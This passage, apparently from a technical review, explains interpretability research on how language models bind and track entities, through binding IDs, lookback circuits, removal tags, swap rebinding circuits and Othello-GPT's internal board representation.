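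Changing the position information so that the two names swapped places hardly changed the answers. This can be consistent with later studies, which find that models retrieve items by position, because a label can itself mean "first pair" or "second pair". Once the model has written that label into a vector, moving the vector doesn't change the label. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits a 2024 study with suggesting that models number the groups this way, in order of appearance.

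Feng and Steinhardt also found that mixtures of labels work as labels, but that the model confuses labels that are close together. With two or three pairs, the labels can easily be far apart, but with twenty they might have to be closer together.

### A circuit that looks up a position

Binding IDs describe what the vectors contain but not which attention heads use them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for those heads in Llama-7B. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes, with phrases such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". No objects move between boxes in these prompts; the next section covers cases where they do. Each object comes before its box label, so the model can't answer by copying what followed "Box F" earlier in the prompt.

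They worked backwards from the output, as in the study of name copying in GPT-2, and found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The table lists the groups in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Where it operates | What it appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The label "F" in the list | Collect information about the surrounding clause |
| Position detectors | The label "F" in the question | Find the position of the matching clause |
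| Position transmitters | The last token | Bring the position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | The last token | Use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it |

To find out what the middle groups carry, the researchers patched the outputs of these heads from one prompt into another. In a simplified example, the correct answer to the first prompt is the third of three objects. The second prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross, and its correct answer is "document". If the heads carry position, the model should answer "cross" after the patch, because the cross is third in the second list. Neither the object nor the label from the first prompt would lead to that answer. About 70% of the heads in the two position groups carried this kind of positional information. The evidence about the structure readers is weaker because it comes only from attention patterns.

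With all other heads replaced by their average activations, the circuit answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Two versions of the model trained further on arithmetic reached 82%, and in them the same circuit alone reached 73% and 72%. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the value fetchers from these versions into the original model, it matched their accuracy. So training on arithmetic seems to have improved a mechanism the model already had, mostly in its last step.

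Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an automated system based on Claude Opus 4.1 re-examine published circuits, including this one. The system found that several value fetchers did not consistently behave as described. Its disagreements with the published account are more informative than its agreements, because Claude could guess a similar algorithm without running any experiments.

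Haklay and colleagues also tested the grouping without relying on anyone's description of the heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The original groups scored 0.17, compared with an average of −0.13 for the automated system's groups and −0.24 for random groups. The four groups therefore capture some real differences, even if the description doesn't fit every head.

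### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced the whole process in larger models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

On their account, the model answers in five steps:

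1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container and the cup the second, and so on.
2. At the token "coffee", it stores copies of the IDs for "second character" and "second container", along with the ID for "second drink".
3. When it reads the question, it copies the IDs for Carla and the cup to the final token.
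4. Attention matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and brings back the ID for "second drink".
5. In later layers, attention uses "second drink" to find "coffee" again, and this time brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two lookups a lookback. A lookback needs two copies of the same information. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and the copy at the later token is the pointer. The information that attention brings back is the payload. In the first lookup, the payload is the ID for "second drink", which then becomes the pointer for the second lookup. The payload of the second lookup is the word "coffee".

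The model here copies an ID to two places, which may be far apart, whereas an induction circuit copies information about a token only to the next position. These models use two lookups, but the architecture doesn't require the second. The first already reaches the token "coffee", so the head could have fetched the word right away.

### Swapping pointers, addresses and payloads

To separate the pointer from the payload, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

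If they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector must already have contained the word. If they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions but is what the lookback account predicts. Carla's drink is the first one in the second story, so the vector contains the pointer "first drink", which leads to beer in the original story. This answer would be hard to explain if the vector contained the drink's name or no information about the drink.

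Another experiment tested what the model stores at the drink tokens, using a second story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink in the reordered story, which changed the drink's IDs but not the word. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the model's answer from coffee to beer. The result shows that the drink tokens contain the IDs, but it can't separate the effects of the address and the payload because the swap changed both.

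The researchers separated the address from the pointer by changing the IDs at their source. They swapped the vectors at the characters and containers while keeping those at the drinks fixed. This changed the pointer but not the address, and when they made the swap in layers 20 to 34, the model gave the other drink. They had to keep the drinks' vectors fixed because the swap would otherwise have changed both copies of the IDs, and the copies would still have matched.

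The stories also test whether the model accounts for what a character can know. The right answer to a question about Bob's belief is "unknown" if he hasn't seen Carla fill the cup, but "coffee" if the text adds that he can observe her actions. The model seems to use a third lookback for this, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom.

Patching that sentence from a story where Bob can see to one where he can't changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would explain this, since patching only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what the payload is. It may be the ordering ID of the character being watched, but this can't be determined from stories with two characters.

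Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The researchers also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and report that the mechanism generalises to another collection of stories about beliefs. However, the first two lookbacks would work equally well for a plain question about what is in Carla's cup, so they tell us more about binding than about beliefs. The stories also contain only two of each kind of thing, so an ordering ID only has to distinguish first from second.

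### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models use position together with two other mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds the number of the clause. For "Who loves pie?" in the opening example, it looks in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", it looks for the item that goes with "Ann".
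- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. The pointer starts at "Ann", and the model copies it to "pie" in the same clause. When "pie" occurs again in the question, the model picks up the pointer there, brings it to the final token and follows it back to "Ann".

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout, but it deals with the problem raised at the start of this section, because the pointer only has to move forwards, from "Ann" to "pie".

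In ordinary texts, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts in which a patch makes each of them predict a different word. Here is their example with four people:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
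| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second text's run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector contains "clause 2", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second clause of the original. If it contains "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If copying the vector has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

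The problem with the third prediction is that "pie" is also the answer to the second text, so the vector might have contained the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. If the vector had already contained the answer, the same patch should have made the model answer "cod", but it didn't. A patch one layer later did. So the earlier vector contained a pointer, and the original text had no "cod" for it to point to.

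They also blocked attention between particular tokens in Gemma-2-2B. In the reflexive mechanism, the word in the question has to pick up a pointer from the same word earlier in the text. When they blocked this connection and the one to the following token in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6% on questions whose answer comes first in its clause. The lexical mechanism shouldn't need this pointer, because the question already contains the word. On questions that mechanism could answer, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the word in the question couldn't attend to any item in the list.

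### What happens in longer lists

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the model's answers after patching. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one that position indicated, so position still roughly guided the answer. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favoured a single item. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it came last, as expected from the causal mask.

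Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of one clause. In the example with four people, the patch gives $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. "Jam" gets the peak of the bell curve, "ale" gets the lexical term plus some of the curve, "pie" gets the reflexive term plus some of the curve, and "tea" gets only the curve's tail.

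They fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's answers and compared the predicted probabilities with the model's actual ones on held-out combinations. The table gives the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over questions about the first, second and third item in a clause. It also includes Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, answering questions about who played what music on which instrument.

| Prediction | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
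|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All three, but position picks exactly one clause | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Position only, picking exactly one clause | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The combined formula clearly predicts the models' answers best. The earlier view holds that position picks out exactly one clause. Its predictions were worse than a uniform guess for Gemma and about level with one for Qwen. They put all the probability on one clause, so they score badly whenever the model answers with the clause next to it. If position is treated as approximate, it predicts the answers better than the other two mechanisms together.

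These scores average the model's answers after patches designed to make the mechanisms disagree. When the researchers instead made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma consistently chose the clause that both pointed to.

The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, which ranged from objects in boxes to dictionaries in Python, and two of the models did all ten. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models. Varying the wording of the clauses made no real difference.

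### Lost in the middle

Language models often use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information from the beginning or end, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect. The blurred positions might help explain it.

To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses and repeated the patching on Gemma-2-2B. The balance between the mechanisms stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the model relied slightly more on position, even though positional information was becoming less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

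A model in this situation would lose its most exact way of finding an item and rely more on a vague one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They measured how the model responded to patches in an artificial task, not its errors on real documents. Also, with the most filler, the weak region covered most of the first half rather than the middle.

The number of items seems to matter more than the length of the text. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-item list, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists. A classifier trained on the model's activations easily identified the first and last clauses but confused those in the middle, and it did so more often as the list grew. This fits the earlier finding that models confuse binding IDs that are close together, although the two studies used different models and lists of very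 different lengths.

### Two facts at one token

In the accounts so far, a token such as "pie" or "coffee" belongs to one group. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied tokens that have to represent more than one group. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as patience or bravery. Using a probe on the vector at the end of a sentence, they could read the traits of both the current character and the previous one. The two traits were represented in nearly unrelated directions, which they call slots.

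The model used the two slots for different purposes. It used the previous-character slot together with the current-character slot to work out who came after Alice in the list. But it didn't use the previous-character slot to answer questions such as who the tall character was, although the probe could recover the answer from that slot.

Some sentences seem to require a model to record two facts at once. Bogdan and Lindsey give the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", the model has to record both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, did badly when asked what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer such questions. They may make better use of the second slot or avoid the problem in some other way.

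### Chains of assignments

Sometimes a model needs several lookups in a row to find an answer. Suppose a program contains the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and the model has to give the value of `z`. The only line that mentions `z` doesn't contain a number, so the model has to go from `z` to `q`, from `q` to `b` and from `b` to 8.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on this task from scratch. It had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line with the question. The answer was one to four steps away, and other chains of assignments served as distractors. The model learned in three phases:

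| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a number |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | The answer is often the number in one of the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Up to more than 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase worked because of how the researchers generated the programs. Long chains tended to start near the top, so the number at their root was often on the first or second line. The model became more than 90% accurate when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% accurate when it was on line 2. One-step chains were harder because their answer could be on any line.

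Wu and colleagues traced how the final model followed a chain by changing the number at its root and patching the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, information about the number moves from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, then to the `z` in the question, and finally to the token where the model answers. Different attention heads carried it at each step, mostly in progressively later layers.

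Each of these steps is an ordinary lookup. At the `b` in `q = b`, the model finds the earlier assignment to `b` and copies its value. It can then do the same at the `q` in the next line. The model can therefore resolve each line as soon as the value it refers to is available, before the question specifies a variable, so it doesn't have to work backwards from the question.

The model still used the shortcut sometimes, even after learning the general method. In programs with chains of two to four steps and the answer in line 1, it moved the number straight to the final token in an early layer. It followed the chain mainly when the shortcut would have failed. For the longest chains, the tracing is incomplete because the signal disappeared partway along.

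The experiment shows that training can find a general method for chains of up to four steps, but not that pretrained language models use the same one. With this method, each further step in the chain requires another layer, because a head can copy a value only after an earlier layer has brought it to the place the head reads from.

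## Following objects as they move between boxes

In the previous section's texts, facts stayed true once stated. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a task in which the facts change. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations, each of which puts new objects into a box, removes objects or moves them to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

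The table follows three of the boxes through one operation of each kind.

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The answer for Box 1 combines objects from three different sentences. For Box 2, the model has to leave out the jar, although the text still contains the statement that the jar is there.

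Kim and Schuster wanted a task without easy cases, which had distorted an earlier result. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes to read the contents of beakers from the activations of two language models, and the probes were right about 75% of the time. But 62.7% of the beakers still had their initial contents, and many others were empty after an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which states the answer. On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. The boxes task therefore has no operation that simply empties a box, and it uses everyday objects that could be in any box.

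In the first tests, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed whenever a box's contents had changed, while GPT-3.5 often succeeded. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because it had been trained on computer code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) supported this with tests on models with published weights.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the task is closer to running a program than to reading, so it may underestimate the models' ability. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and tested models and 48 people on them. Models with only 410 million parameters did as well as people, and two with about 70 billion made almost no mistakes. However, they asked where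 an object was, not what a place contained. Finding the last sentence that moves an object may often be enough to locate it, but to list a box's contents, a model has to consider every sentence that affects the box.

### Updating while reading or gathering at the end

A model could do the boxes task in two ways. It could update a representation of all seven boxes as it reads, then read off the contents of the box the question asks about. Or it could wait until the question specifies a box, then gather the information relevant to that box from the sentences.

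In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of each method, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set to predict where each object was (one of the seven boxes or "not present") and another to predict only whether each object was in the box being asked about.

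For objects that the text had mentioned, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Another set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. So the last vector contains information about all the objects, but apparently not about which box each one is in.

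The 0.9 figure is less impressive than it looks, because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would also score well. Tang and colleagues report more informative figures in an appendix. The probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

The model might instead store each box's contents at the sentence that last changed them. To test this, the researchers trained probes at the box labels in the operations. The probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. This is evidence against running updates, but the probes read only the last layer and could have missed a record in the middle layers.

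Even if the model waits for the question, it could apply the operations in order as the last token passes through the layers. Box 1 first contains the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. If successive layers worked through these stages, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues instead found that the earlier and final contents became readable in about the same layers, however many operations had affected the box. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

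These findings come from models that often fail at the task. With the prompts used for the probes, CodeLlama-13B listed the contents of a non-empty box exactly right only 12.6% of the time after one operation and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B did much better when its prompt included two worked examples (91.3% after one operation and 57.3% after seven), but the probing experiments left the examples out. The test of earlier states used only questions that the model had answered correctly, but a model that did the task reliably might still work differently.

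### How the model adds an object

The sentence "Put the watch into Box 1" has almost the same effect on the answer as "The watch is in Box 1", and CodeLlama-13B processes them similarly. For objects in the initial description, Tang and colleagues found the same four stages as in the circuit for boxes with fixed contents. The first stage collects information at the box's label in the list, and the last, which runs at the final token, copies the object.

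They then traced the circuit for an object that a "put" sentence had added. It also had four stages, and shared many heads with the first circuit in the two later stages but few in the two earlier ones. Because different heads can do the same job, the researchers then swapped one group of heads at a time between the circuits. The earliest group was the most interchangeable, even though the circuits shared few heads there. Both circuits also used the same directions in the residual stream to pass on an object's position.

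Adding an object therefore needs no update to a stored list. The model can retrieve the peach and the watch separately at the end, but it doesn't combine them well. After a single "put", CodeLlama-13B's first word was an object from the right box 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only about 19% of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the new ones, but not both.

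### The removal tag

Removal is harder to explain by retrieval because the model has to avoid an object that the text places in the box. Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit with and without a "remove" sentence. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit least, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object also fell in the ranking, though by less, when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

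The researchers proposed that the model marks the object with a removal tag, which lowers its chance of appearing in the answer. Probes at both the object's name and the box's label in the "remove" sentence could detect whether the object had been removed. To find out which position the model used, the researchers erased the directions the probes had found. Erasing them at the object's name in early layers made the model list the removed object again, but erasing them at the box's label did not.

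So the part of the tag that affects the answer is attached to the jar alone, and it suppresses the jar for every box, not just Box 2. This still works in the original task because each object occurs in only one box. If the jar has left Box 2 and no later sentence puts it somewhere else, it isn't in any box.

When an object moves, the model combines the two mechanisms by tagging the object as removed and linking it to its new box. Exactly how the tag lowers the object's rank is still unclear, because attempts to trace a specific circuit for it failed.

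### Failures that the tag predicts

If removal applies everywhere, the model should make mistakes that the original task could not reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three situations. The table gives the share in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of those mistakes repaired by erasing the tag at whichever single layer worked best.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Repaired |
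|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, the text removes it from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The example with two pills is the clearest test, because two boxes can each contain a pill without any mistake in the text. Both models often left out the second pill, and erasing the tag fixed about three quarters of these failures, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of them. The hat example is less clear because the instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one is a mistake, and a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant the hat in Box 3.

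Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B much less when the peach was later put back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to detect that the "put" came after the "remove", which erasing a tag doesn't help with. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed here, so its 50% repair rate is based on only about three examples. Either Llama uses the order of operations to some extent, or the later "put" outweighs the tag.

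### Swapping the contents of two boxes

The operations so far name the objects they affect. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a swap operation that names only the boxes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, the question is what Box R contains. The answer is the sock, although no sentence mentions the sock together with Box R.

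They also compared two hypotheses. The model might rewrite the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it might leave the original pairs alone and redirect the lookup when the question comes. To illustrate the second hypothesis, suppose each box shares a label with its object, as in the binding-ID account: 0 for Box R and the rabbit, 1 for Box S and the sock, and 2 for Box T and the toy. For a question about Box R, the model would replace label 0 with 1 and fetch the sock from the sentence that introduced it. For Box S it would replace 1 with 0, and for Box T it would keep 2.

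Oh and Demberg tested this on two Gemma and two Llama instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Patching showed that information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer in later layers. Information about the boxes came mainly from the swap sentence onwards and reached the answer through several other positions. If the models had rewritten the boxes' contents at the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through its new box.

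They also patched the full stop after the swap sentence and, separately, the colon after "Answer", and asked about each of the three boxes. Patching the full stop mainly affected the box that the example's question was about, while patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect on all three. If the model had fully updated the boxes' contents at the swap, patching the full stop should have changed the answers for all three boxes. So the model partly processes the swap while reading, but mostly determines what is in the box after the question.

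### The rebinding circuit

The heads responsible form a chain. One group passes on information about which boxes the text swapped, and another uses it to update the label for Box R. The next group carries the updated label to the colon, where the last group uses the label to attend to "sock" and copy that word. For each model, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside this circuit with averages and counted how often the right object still scored highest among the three.

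| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Oh and Demberg give the size as 3 to 10% of the model's components, and the counts in the table come to 4 to 11% of the heads. These heads preserve most of the accuracy, while random sets of the same size score little better than chance.

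The evidence that the heads compare labels is more mixed. In Gemma-9B, changing the label in the queries of the heads that bring an item to the colon made them switch to an item with the other label in 47% of cases, and changing the labels in the keys did so in 31%. If the heads match labels, changing both should restore the match, and the rate did fall to 12%, not far above the 6% for a random change. In Gemma-12B, though, changing the queries had less effect than a random change by this measure, and in the Llama models changing both sides didn't restore the match. The models seem to share the general route, but the details of the matching are well supported only in Gemma-9B.

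### Comparing the two accounts

Oh and Demberg consider their results consistent with those of Tang and colleagues. In both studies, the model leaves the original facts where they are in the text, doesn't build a full list of the new contents, and mostly works out the answer after it receives the question.

The studies differ on what happens next. For puts and removals, the model seems to collect relevant objects in parallel, with tags suppressing some of them. For a swap, the circuit has to find the other box before it can find the object. These findings are compatible. Tang and colleagues looked in earlier layers for the box's earlier contents, but the swap circuit changes a label before it fetches any object. It could go through several steps without the rabbit ever appearing as an intermediate answer, and probes for contents would miss those steps.

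The difference in tasks could explain this. In Tang and colleagues' texts, a model can find the watch by looking for objects mentioned with Box 1. The same approach gives the wrong answer after a swap, because the only object mentioned with Box R is the rabbit. The difference in models could also explain it. Tang and colleagues used base models, which often failed, while three of Oh and Demberg's four instruction-trained models were almost always right. Neither study ran both tasks on the same model, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

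Kim and Schuster had already devised an operation that could help, "Move contents of Box N to Box M". Like a swap, it doesn't name the objects, but it appears in the same kind of text as puts and removals. If the difference comes from the task, a model that collects the watch in parallel should switch to a chain of lookups for this operation.

Oh and Demberg found similar results with more boxes and with an extra swap as a distraction. But they didn't study a long series of swaps in which the object keeps changing boxes. The chain would then need more steps, and the number of layers could become a limit.

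### A model that represents the whole board

A much smaller model does represent everything at once. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only lists of moves such as "C4, D3", without the rules or any picture of the board.

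Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't merely memorised games, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of training, the model still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board. Its predicted set of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce,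 with 0.06 errors on average.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which raised their accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

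A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. A linear probe for "black" would need one direction on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered ones, but its weights are fixed. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the relative labels are natural for a model that predicts both players' moves. With these labels, a legal move for either player must trap a line of "yours" against one of "mine".

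The new probes also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, and the predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors.

The linear probes that failed on Othello-GPT might have suggested that it had no usable picture of the board. The low scores for all seven boxes could in principle have a similar cause, since Tang and colleagues tried only linear probes with one natural set of labels. But their patching of the put circuit and the failures of removal also point to gathering at the end, and neither depends on those probes.

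### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Finding the empty squares is easy because a square is empty until someone plays there. Heads in the first layer pass on which moves have occurred, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Ownership is harder to determine because one move can flip distant discs and the same disc can change owner many times.

The transformer can't track the board as a person would, by taking the finished board from the previous move and applying the new move. Suppose the board is complete by layer 5. At the next move, layer 5 can read only what earlier layers wrote at previous positions, so it can't use the finished board. A reader made this point in a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024. Anything the model uses from earlier moves must therefore be only partly computed.

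The interim report proposes that the model combines many local rules, each of which is usually but not always right. One rule shifts the model's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The report's evidence is this example, the way the model's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, and hundreds of neurons that respond to particular patterns on the board. Most of those neurons concern which moves are legal, so they are weaker evidence about how the model computes the board. The report doesn't rule out that the model also uses a more compact algorithm.

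*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes attention heads that roughly copy each square's colour from earlier moves, and presents this as part of the computation. It also gives mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, though it tested only a narrow set of them. Copying colours would bring the model closer to updating an earlier board, but the copied colours could still be provisional.

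The model doesn't always need the full board to work out the legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and simpler rules may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

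### Why the two kinds of model differ

Neither Othello-GPT nor the language models keep a finished record and update it with each new token. Othello-GPT works out the entire board again at every move, while the language models seem to work out only the box in the question.

A likely reason is that Othello-GPT needs the entire board to predict well. Legal moves can be anywhere, and a single disc can decide whether a move is legal. Training therefore penalises a missing or wrong part of the board at every move, in millions of games. By contrast, after "Put the watch into Box 1", a language model can usually predict the next few words without working out what is in Box 5. Even when a question comes, it concerns only one box. Training on ordinary text therefore does little to make the model work out answers in advance to questions that may never come.

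Updates also differ in whether they name the things they change. An Othello move such as C4 doesn't list the discs it flips, so a model can't find their colours by looking up the last move that names them. A sentence about boxes usually names both the object and the box. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why their models differ from small transformers trained on permutations, which combine updates over successive layers. Othello also always uses the same 64 squares, while the objects and places in ordinary text change from one passage to the next, so a model can't set aside a fixed direction for each one.

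The type of model seems to matter less. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven language models on Othello moves, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and finding that they all learned the layout of the board. Architectures used for ordinary language models can evidently learn a full state when the training requires it.

Training on moves alone doesn't guarantee an equally accurate internal board, though. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, part of which they kept for testing. This model predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe was wrong about 9.4% of the time. These games differ from the random ones in both strategy and number, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. To test the role of training directly, researchers could train one model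 on texts with questions about every box after every operation and another on texts with a question about a single box at the end, then use the same probes on both.

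## Tracking a single bit: parity and the last write

The smallest state a model might need to track is one bit. Shalizi, whose notebook describes attention as kernel smoothing, gives the even process as an example. A machine with two states, A and B, writes a string of 0s and 1s. In state A, it tosses a coin to decide whether to write a 0 and stay in A or write a 1 and move to B. In state B, it always writes a 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, and "010" never occurs.

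Predicting the next symbol requires knowing only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely. Shalizi argues that this requires one bit of persistent state, which transformers don't have. A transformer's context has a maximum length, so its prediction depends only on a fixed number of recent tokens. In his view, such a model can only approximate the even process, using more special rules as the context gets longer. With enough data, a model that reads 3,000 tokens would do better than one that reads 1,000, but neither would learn the simple two-state description.

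### Finding the bit by lookup

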